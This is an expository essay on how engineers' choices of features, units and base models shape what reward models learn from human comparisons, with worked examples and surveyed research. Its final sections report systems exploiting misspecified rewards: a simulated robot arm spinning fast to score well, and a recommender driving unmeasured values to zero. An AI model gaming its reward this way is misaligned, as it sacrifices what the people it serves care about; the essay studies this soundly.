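# Engineers' representation choices as hidden value judgments in learned objectives

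## How human approval becomes an objective

A learned objective is a goal that an AI system acquires from human judgments instead of from a programmer's rule. Developers show people examples of a system's behavior, record which ones the people approve of, and fit a mathematical function that scores new behavior roughly as those people would. They then train the system to earn high scores. Researchers first tried the method on simulated control tasks and video games, and developers of the leading chatbots now use it widely.

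Approval data consists of human judgments, either ratings or choices between two outputs. These judgments cover only a small part of what the system will later encounter, so it has to generalize to cases nobody judged. How it generalizes depends on what people approved and on the representation, the form in which each case reaches the learner. Engineers choose that form when they decide which properties of a situation the input records, how it divides text or time, and which earlier model does the encoding.

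### States, actions, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heat whenever the room is below 70". The reward is a number the designer assigns to each outcome, here +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random. Over many rounds, it shifts toward the actions that brought more reward and ends up with a sensible policy. In general, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and designers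 often multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 so that they count for less.

The designer's choice of what the state includes matters here as much as the reward does. If the state includes only the temperature, the thermostat cannot heat an occupied room and leave an equally cold empty one unheated, because the two rooms are the same state and a policy assigns one action to each state.

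Writing the reward by hand works well for a thermostat. It also works for some much harder tasks, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, and developers of current language models rely heavily on such checks. But nobody has a formula for a good condolence letter, and Lambert considers it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function. Lambert also notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one themselves. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of answers and infer a reward from them.

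### From comparisons to a score

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a language model, the usual reinforcement learning setup has only one step. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends with a single score for that response. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons of responses, fit a scoring function to those comparisons, and train the model to raise its score.

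To collect comparisons, developers show a rater one prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Many interfaces also ask how much better. Lambert describes five-point scales, which run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales, which have no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce the eight-point answers to a choice of A or B before training. The chosen response may not be correct, or even good, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative.

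Fitting a score means building a reward model, a model that takes any situation or output and returns a number, r. What links the numbers to the raters' choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater will pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

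The computer adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unlikely choice changes the scores more than a likely one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that human values really are single numbers.

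Engineers also have to decide what the raters were responding to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people comparing two short clips of behavior prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a fast car heading straight for a brick wall but stops before the crash, and the second shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, because only the second contains a penalty. Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by regret instead, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available, and this favors the escape. They collected real choices from people in a simple grid world, and the two assumptions produced different objectives from the same choices. The regret assumption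 predicted those choices better and led to policies that served human interests better.

In the last step, the developers draw a batch of prompts, have the language model generate responses, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximize: average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

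The distance compares the probabilities that the two models assign to responses, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Developers want this limit because the score is only a proxy for what people would say, and optimizing for it hard enough produces responses that score well but are not good. Nobody has rated the responses that the reward model scores at this stage, because the language model has only just written them. Training therefore already extends human approval to unrated cases, well before customers use the model.

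### Who supplies the features and who supplies the weights

Much of the theory of learned rewards uses a simple form in which the division of labor is easy to see:

r(s) = w·φ(s)

Here s is the thing to score. The feature map φ turns it into a list of numbers, its features, each of which measures one property. The list w holds one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses mushroom foraging as its example. Suppose the two features are zestiness and size in centimeters, and a forager compares mushrooms A = (1, 6) and B = (5, 4). A weight of −0.25 on zestiness and 0 on size gives A a score of −0.25 and B a score of −1.25. The difference is 1, so the probability that the forager prefers A is again 0.73. A weight of 0 on zestiness and 0.5 on size would give the same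 probability, so one comparison isn't enough to tell whether the forager dislikes zest or likes large mushrooms.

Engineers choose the features φ, and raters provide evidence about the weights w only through their choices. Peng and colleagues point out that a comparison can show that one mushroom is better without showing why, and that a chef may want a delicious mushroom while a collector wants an exotic-looking one. Suppose a collector does the rating and φ has no entry for looks. The fitting procedure still has to account for the collector's choices, so it will attribute them to zestiness or size where these correlate with looks, and treat them as noise where they don't.

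In a reward model built from a language model, φ is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the text, and w is a small final layer that turns the list into a score. Engineers choose the pretrained network that computes these features, but they don't write the features by hand. φ and w are also less separate than in the mushroom case, because training on comparisons usually adjusts the network along with the final layer, so the approval data reshape φ as well as set w.

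### How few cases people rate

Approval data are sparse when they cover few of the cases a system will meet. Public datasets give an idea of the scale. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models, uses 60,000 comparisons for training, of which 12,000 come with critiques derived from human ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) combines eight sources with about 796,000 samples, but GPT-4 annotated at least 360,000 of them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons, the largest curated collection they knew of. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which yielded about one million pairs, and language models did part of the labeling even there.

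In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That is roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, users send 60,000 messages in about two seconds, a million in 35 seconds, and 40 million, the total number of Skywork comparisons, in 23 minutes.

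Today's volume is probably well above that. OpenAI counted "over half a billion" users when it gave the daily figure, and a year later BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported about twice as many. The range of cases has also widened. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people have tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

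These crude ratios overstate the real gap, because the leading companies hold private approval data of unknown size and many messages resemble one that a rater has already judged. How much they overstate it depends on what "resemble" means. Two requests for medical advice, one from a nurse and one from a frightened teenager, may be nearly identical under one representation and far apart under another. If they are nearly identical, a rating of the answer to the nurse carries over almost unchanged to the answer to the teenager.

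### Where engineers choose a representation

Between the raters' clicks and the finished objective, engineers make a number of such choices.

- They select the features, and so fix which properties of a situation the reward can depend on at all.
- They group situations that differ in some respect and treat each group as one state, a step known as state abstraction.
- They cut time, doses and other continuous quantities into separate steps or bins, which is discretization.
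- They adopt a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units, or tokens, that a language model reads.
- They cap the length of text that the reward model takes in, as Liu and colleagues did at 16,000 tokens.
- They pick the base model, the pretrained model from which they build the reward model.
- They design the rating form, and with it decide whether a rater can record a tie, a degree of preference or a reason.

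Other teams often reuse such choices. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

The thesis to test is that engineers' representation choices partly determine what approval implies about cases that people haven't rated, and that engineers rarely present these choices as value judgments.

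A value judgment is a choice between options that would rank some outcomes differently, where neither the facts nor the approval data settle which ranking is right. Leaving a mushroom's appearance out of φ is a value judgment if it changes which mushrooms rank highest and the available comparisons are consistent with both rankings. Switching to a faster tokenizer that leaves every ranking unchanged is not. Some philosophers would dispute this definition because it considers only the effects of a choice and ignores the engineer's intentions.

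A value judgment is hidden when the people it affects could not discover it from the approval data or from the developers' account of what the system should do, even if the code is public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses "hidden" in a similar sense when it warns that reward learning with the Bradley–Terry formula can act as a "hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking for the group. The formula is public, but a rater who compares two responses has no reason to suspect that it also determines how much her vote counts against someone else's.

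Developers usually explain representation choices in engineering terms. Liu and colleagues set their length cap so that most samples would not be cut off, and they used base models no larger than 8 billion parameters because larger ones cost more to train and are less practical to deploy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) are an exception, writing in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a developer's choice of base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance."

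## Why the same approvals can imply opposite verdicts

Suppose the developers of a hospital robot that carries supplies between wards show a nurse recordings of two runs. Run A was one unit quieter than run B on the hospital's noise scale and 10 minutes faster. The nurse prefers A. The developers want to infer from this whether she would prefer a run that is one unit quieter but 10 minutes slower than another.

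Her answer doesn't settle that, because she may have been thinking of sleeping patients or of a late delivery. A reward model will still score the two new runs, and which one gets the higher score can depend on whether an engineer recorded time in 20-minute or 5-minute units.

### One approval, two time units

Take the simple reward model r = w·φ with two features, quiet and speed. Subtracting B's features from A's gives

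d = (1, c)

where 1 is the extra quiet and c is 10 minutes expressed in the engineer's unit. In 20-minute units c is 0.5, and in 5-minute units it is 2.

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. With the Bradley–Terry formula, each nudge is

change in w = η × (1 − P) × d

Here η is a small positive step size and P is the probability that the model currently gives to the nurse's choice. Both η and 1 − P are positive, so every nudge is a positive multiple of d, and so is their sum:

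w = αd = (α, αc), with α > 0

The quieter, slower run differs from its rival by (1, −c). Its lead in score is therefore

w·(1, −c) = α(1 − c²)

| Features | Time unit | c | Learned weights | Lead of the quieter, slower run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet, speed | 20 minutes | 0.5 | (α, 0.5α) | 0.75α |
| quiet, speed | 10 minutes | 1 | (α, α) | 0 |
| quiet, speed | 5 minutes | 2 | (α, 2α) | −3α |
| speed only | any | c | αc | −αc² |

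The model favors quiet when time is measured in 20-minute units and speed when it is measured in 5-minute units. The c is squared because the time unit enters twice. A smaller unit increases the weight that the model learns for speed, and it also makes the time gap between the new runs a larger number. As a result, the 20-minute model treats 10 minutes as worth a quarter of a unit of quiet, while the 5-minute model treats them as worth four units.

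Both models fit the nurse's answer equally well. Suppose training stops for each model when it gives her actual choice a probability of 88%, which corresponds to a lead of 2 for run A. The 20-minute model then gives a 77% probability that she would take the quieter, slower run, while the 5-minute model gives 23%.

If "quiet" is dropped from the features, only speed can explain the approval, so the faster run scores higher whatever the time unit. If the nurse chose A to let the patients sleep, her approval now counts in favor of louder runs. Two runs that differ only in noise get the same score, however often she picks the quieter one. This is called aliasing, which means that the learner can't distinguish situations that people would judge differently.

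Engineers usually avoid depending on the choice of unit by standardizing, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. The unit cancels out, but the trade-off between quiet and speed then depends on which runs the developers happened to record, because c becomes 10 minutes divided by the standard deviation of the recorded run times. If we hold the noise scale fixed, a standard deviation of 20 minutes gives c = 0.5 and one of 5 minutes gives c = 2. Standardizing also doesn't help with redundant features. At c = 0.8 the quieter run leads by 0.36α, but if the engineer enters speed twice under two names, the quieter run trails by 0.28α.

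### What comparisons leave open

As with the mushrooms, more than one set of weights fits the same comparison, so we can get both verdicts without changing the time unit. In 20-minute units, the weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both give run A a lead of 1.25 over run B. On the new choice, the first set puts the quieter run ahead by 0.75, and the second puts it behind by 0.25. Gradient descent reaches (1, 0.5), or a multiple of it, only because it starts at zero and moves along d, the direction in which the two options differ. A comparison constrains the weights only along that direction, so we can add any multiple of a perpendicular one, here (0.5, −1), without changing the fit.

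The same gap appears in the formal guarantees for this method. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Let e be the learned weights minus the true ones, dᵢ the feature difference in comparison i, k the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

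√(average of (e·dᵢ)²) ≤ C × √((k + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. The right side shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate. But the left side measures error only along the differences that raters saw. If every quieter run in the data is also faster in the same proportion, an error of 1,000 × (0.5, −1) counts as zero.

This matters once a system acts on the scores. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action falls at least 0.1 short of the best achievable expected reward, no matter how many comparisons it learned from. Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking down actions that are poorly represented in the data. The resulting policy is near-optimal if the data cover the relevant directions well enough. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the analysis to a learner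 whose features are distorted by mistaken beliefs about the situation. Its guarantee also weights errors by the directions in the data, but those directions now come from the distorted features.

### Similarity decides the rest

Another way to write the robot calculation makes the role of representation clearer. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are, and the simplest kernel is the dot product of their features. An appendix to Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, gives the relevant result, the representer theorem. Many different weights may fit the training data equally well, and the smallest such set is always a weighted sum of the training examples' own features. The score of a new case is therefore

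score(new) = α₁ × k(case 1, new) + α₂ × k(case 2, new) + …

where k is the kernel and each α reflects the judgments people gave. Every old judgment carries over to the new case in proportion to similarity. For the robot, the similarity between the nurse's comparison and the new one is 1 − c². In 20-minute units it is positive, and her approval of A counts toward the quieter run. In 5-minute units it is negative, and the same approval counts against it.

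Which solution counts as "smallest" also depends on how developers measure the size of the weights. They often add regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. Penalizing the squares of the weights gives the solution above, which spreads credit over both features. Penalizing their absolute values puts all the credit on whichever feature has the larger number in d. With A's lead again at 2, switching from squares to absolute values changes the forecast for the quieter, slower run from 77% to 88% in 20-minute units, and from 23% to 12% in 5-minute units.

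No single engineer sets c in a large reward model, but small design choices change which cases the model treats as similar. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same comparisons and the same penalty. The explicit kind has the usual final layer of weights. The implicit kind computes the reward from the probability the network assigns to the response, relative to a reference model. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but comparably or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

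Razin and colleagues' explanation is that approval of one response in an explicit model spreads to others with a similar internal representation, while in an implicit model the spread depends more on the exact tokens. Raising the reward of one response in an implicit model can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. On a puzzle about finding routes through graphs, the implicit models recognized correct answers 99.3% of the time even though they could not produce one.

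### When more approvals help

More data can remove the effect of the time unit completely. Suppose the developers ask many times about both kinds of choice, and nurses pick A over B 88% of the time but pick the quieter, slower run only 27% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rates into leads of 2 and −1:

w₁ + c·w₂ = 2
w₁ − c·w₂ = −1

So w₁ is 0.5 and c·w₂ is 1.5, which makes 10 minutes worth three units of quiet. Halving the time unit doubles c and halves w₂, so every verdict stays the same. The unit still has some influence when there are only a few answers or a strong penalty on large weights, but that influence fades as answers accumulate.

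This works because the model includes both features, the comparisons vary them separately, and the nurses' inconsistency is informative. If any of these conditions fails, more data may not help.

If the model lacks a feature, more comparisons only refine the best explanation that doesn't use it. Teaching risk, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the true reward can depend on features the model lacks.

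If the model has a feature that never varies in the data, the feature's weight stays where it was when training started. Suppose the engineer adds a feature for collisions with a starting weight of zero, and no recorded run includes a collision. After a million comparisons the weight is still zero, so collisions don't affect the reward the model assigns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that if a learned reward is moved to an environment where the system can reach very different states, it will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads the learner to one generalization over others that fit equally well.

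Perfectly consistent raters reveal less about their values than raters who sometimes err. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. A rater who never errs will always rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 5, which makes the gamble a bad idea, or 15, which makes it a good one. Even infinitely many such rankings can't distinguish the two cases. Rankings with mistakes can, if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, because people make more of them when options are close in value.

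Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of it when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. If the robot only chooses between runs that differ as A and B do, all the reward models in the table work equally well, since each scores the quieter, faster run higher. The representation matters when the system faces a trade-off that raters have not judged.

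### Grue, the ugly duckling and no free lunch

Philosophers and statisticians met this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983), based on lectures from 1953, presents the best-known version. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t, so nothing has to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after t.

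Whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on the vocabulary you start with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if examined before t and otherwise green. For someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, "green" is the word that needs a time in its definition, because it means grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. The two vocabularies are formally symmetrical, so the mention of a time is not a reason to reject "grue". Goodman concludes, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He argues that people rightly project "green" onto new cases because it is entrenched, having been used in many past predictions. The riddle establishes that evidence needs a vocabulary before it supports any prediction, but not that all vocabularies are equally good.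 The nurse's approval also has a grue-like reading, in which quieter is better when the run is also faster and worse when it isn't.

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 shows that, for any finite number of distinct objects, each pair agrees on exactly half of all possible properties, so an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. A property here is any way of dividing the objects into those that have it and those that don't. For example, one run might be quiet and fast, a second quiet and slow, and a third loud and fast. If only "quiet" and "fast" count as properties, the first run shares one property with each of the others, and those two share none. But three runs allow eight possible properties, including odd ones like "is either the loud run or the slow one", and every pair of runs agrees on exactly four of them.

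The theorem holds only if all properties count equally, and nobody measures similarity that way. It is useful because it shows that similarity depends on someone selecting or weighting the properties. If a kernel counted them all equally, every unrated run would be equally similar to every rated one, and the reward model would give all unrated runs the same score.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concern learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a learner who predicts each morning for three days, based on the previous days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong on all three days in another, wrong on one day in three histories,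 and wrong on two days in the remaining three. Averaged over the histories, each rule is wrong half the time, including the rule that expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

The original theorems generalize this to classification, where a method learns from labeled examples and then labels new ones. They apply only to errors on cases outside the training data because, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, a method's ability to reproduce its training data is usually not of interest and could mislead. They also may not hold when predictions are scored as anything other than right or wrong.

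The main criticism, noted in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), is that the argument averages over all probability distributions as if they were equally likely. This assumes a world where past cases carry no information about new ones, so unsurprisingly all methods are equally useless there. Wolpert replied that other assumptions about the world could favor any method over any other, so anyone who prefers a method has to justify the assumption behind it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's equal weighting also needs a justification and never got one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler patterns are more probable, instead of all being equally likely, some methods do better than others.

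The criticism doesn't apply to a weaker theorem, because it involves no averaging. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well, so every such rule has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take both data and a model that the user supplies, and that one can justify these methods as doing well relative to that model. In reward learning, the feature map is a large part of that model. The theorems show that someone has to supply a feature map, but they don't settle which one to supply or whether supplying it is a value judgment.

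### An experiment with human moral judgments

Wynn and colleagues measured how much the choice of similarity matters when a system learns human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. They had 200 people rate the actions from 0 to 100 on morality, honesty, fairness and seven other scales, and averaged 20 ratings for each. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs.

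The learner was a simple statistical program that took its similarities from one of 20 language models and could not change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose an action from a short menu and received that action's human rating, with a little noise added. It trained on 25 actions. The researchers then turned learning off and had it choose among the other 25, whose ratings it had never received.

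The more closely a language model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner did on new actions. For morality, the rank correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.77 when the researchers compared only the similarities between practiced and new actions, and 0.50 when they compared only those among practiced actions. This fits the kernel formula, which uses a new case's similarity to old cases to apply the old judgments to it.

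In a control experiment, the researchers ran the learner twice on the same moral ratings, first with people's own similarity ratings and then with similarity based only on the number of characters in each description. On new actions, the learner's choices had an average morality rating of 71.3 with human similarity, and about 18 were rated below 50. With length-based similarity, the average was 51.6 and about 438 were rated below 50.

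Correlations across 20 models could reflect some other advantage of the better models, but Wynn and colleagues also gradually shifted each model's similarities toward the human ones, and every model's performance improved. In simulations, corrupting the similarities enough made the learner do worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

The results have exceptions. Human-likeness didn't help the learner predict which new actions people would find difficult, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. During practice on morality, learners with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50, but these were mostly borderline cases, and severe ones became rarer.

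The study is also small and artificial. All 50 actions came from one category of one dataset, the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging removed their disagreements. Unlike most reward models, the learner used fixed similarities. When the researchers had nine large chat models choose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-likeness and average rating fell to 0.1. Those models had already been trained extensively on human preferences, so the task was too easy to show differences between them.

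A representation also doesn't have to be human-like to learn well from few examples. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. Models whose similarities were very close to people's or very far from them learned new categories from a few examples better than models in between. The paper explains this by analogy with a noisy messenger, who conveys nothing if wrong half the time but is as informative when nearly always wrong as when nearly always right. Image categories have agreed labels to check against, but the hospital has no such label for the run the nurse never judged.

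## Choosing the features a reward can depend on

If the hospital's engineers leave noise out of the robot's features, the robot will credit the nurse's approval of a quiet run to speed instead. The possible harm depends on how much of what she cares about is missing from the features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a way to calculate it.

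### Teaching risk

The learner in this model imitates a teacher's demonstrations instead of fitting comparisons. It looks for a policy that produces the same features as the teacher's behavior. The true reward for a state s is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the state's feature vector and the weights w* are scaled to length 1, but the learner sees only Aφ(s). The matrix A can delete features or blend several into one, so states that differ in φ may look the same to the learner.

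Some changes in φ(s) leave Aφ(s) exactly as it was. These are the directions v with Av = 0, and the teaching risk ρ measures how strongly the true reward can depend on them:

ρ = the largest value of w*·v over all v of length 1 with Av = 0

This equals the length of the part of w* that the learner can't see. It ranges from 0, when the true reward depends only on what the learner sees, to 1, when the reward depends only on what the learner doesn't see.

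To connect this number to behavior, Haug and colleagues add up each feature over everything a policy does, discounting later steps. If the learner's totals match the teacher's to within ε, as seen through A, then

gap in true reward < ε/σ + ρ × D

The term ε/σ covers imperfect imitation. σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference perpendicular to all the invisible directions, so when σ is small, a large real difference can look small to the learner. D is the greatest distance between the true feature totals of any two policies, which is roughly how much the system's choices can change. Practice can shrink ε, but ρ × D stays the same however many demonstrations the teacher gives, and lowering ρ requires a different A.

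Their smallest example is a row of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step, turning back at the ends. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The weights w* are (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), divided by √2.5 to give a length of 1. Suppose the learner first has a sensor only in the middle cell, and engineers then add others.

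| Cells the learner can sense | Weights it can't see, before normalizing | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| 3 and 5 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | √(1.5/2.5) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | √(0.5/2.5) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

With only the middle sensor, a perfect demonstration can teach the worst possible policy. The best policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. From cells 1, 2 and 3, it reaches the middle after two, one and zero steps. The mirror-image policy heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, reaching the middle after the same numbers of steps from cells 5, 4 and 3. All starting cells are equally likely, so the middle sensor's total is the same for both policies. A learner that matches the demonstration's total exactly may therefore go left. With the weights as listed and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy earns about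 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2.

The teacher can limit the loss from a misreading by giving a demonstration that earns less reward. If she goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, she earns only 2.1, but the worst misreading of that demonstration leads to a loss of 2.1 instead of 6.2.

What the sensors measure matters more than how many there are. Three cell sensors leave a risk of 0.45, while a single sensor that reports the agent's position, from −2 at the left end to 2 at the right, brings the risk to 0 because the true reward is exactly half the position. But you need to know the true reward to see that position is the right thing to measure. The teacher that Haug and colleagues imagine does know it. In each round she picks, from a fixed list of teachable features, the one that lowers the risk most, and in their experiments this worked better than picking at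 random. Developers who collect approval data don't have the teacher's knowledge, because they collect the data to find out what the true reward is.

Teaching risk describes the worst case, and in larger grids learners often did well despite a fairly high risk. It also depends on the units used for each feature. In the previous section, the nurses' answers implied that 10 minutes were worth three units of quiet. With those weights, dropping quiet from the features gives a risk of 0.16 if the engineer records time in 20-minute units and 0.55 in 5-minute units. D changes with the units too, so the risk means little without D.

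### Optimizing what remains

A system that optimizes its reward hard can do more damage than one that imitates a teacher, because it has a reason to use up whatever the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this happens. They make four main assumptions:

- A person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, varies continuously and strictly rises with each of them.
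- Resources are limited. The cost of a state also strictly rises with each attribute, so once the limit binds, more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest possible value.
- The system gets a fixed proxy reward that strictly rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. Over time, it pushes this proxy as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

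This need not be bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem guarantees harm under one condition. For every level of utility, the set of states that reach it with the available resources, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or brings utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimization ends below any given level of utility when an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, harm is not guaranteed for at least some proxy.

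In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below 0, and the system raises revenue and engagement together. As the proxy reward rises, utility first climbs from 16 to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, where revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are 0.

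If the designers had rewarded diversity and well-being instead, utility would also end at 14.1, but revenue and engagement would be at 0. In this example, the choice of features determines which of the things people care about the system gives up, but doesn't change the final total.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first result but argues that the compactness condition doesn't explain the harm. Under the theorem, optimization would be bad if the floors were low, but they may not be. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the floors are 0 and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes x alone ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls if the world started at (3, 3), where it was 6, but rises slightly if the world started at (2, 2). Compactness also rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do damage even when utility has such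 a limit.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When the condition holds, full optimization of the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For the hospital, the condition would mean that no gain in speed could make up for the loudest possible runs. Ward staff could probably judge whether that is true, which they could not do for compactness, but someone has to think of noise before asking them.

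Both versions describe the long run, but the recommender did improve things for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest changing the proxy as people's priorities shift, or making the system leave omitted attributes unchanged. Neth replies that these remedies require measuring the attributes that designers left out because they couldn't measure them.

### Features that only happen to track approval

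An engineer might respond by including every feature that anyone could care about. Adding a feature never raises the teaching risk, because it can only reduce the number of invisible directions. But it also gives the reward model more ways to fit the same approvals, and some of them will be wrong.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. One had to touch a target with a two-jointed arm, another to feed a person with a spoon, and a third to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so the researchers could check what the reward model had learned. They gave the model 52,326 comparisons per task and every input needed to work out the true reward.

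| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted new comparisons well but still produced bad behavior. The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the bad behavior.

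In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. The learned reward's inputs also included joint angles and speeds, and high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. Few training examples showed anything like that, so the small error in the weight on speed had hardly reduced accuracy. But the error had a decisive effect once the robot could move much faster than in the training data. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, and the more of them they left in, the worse the robot did.

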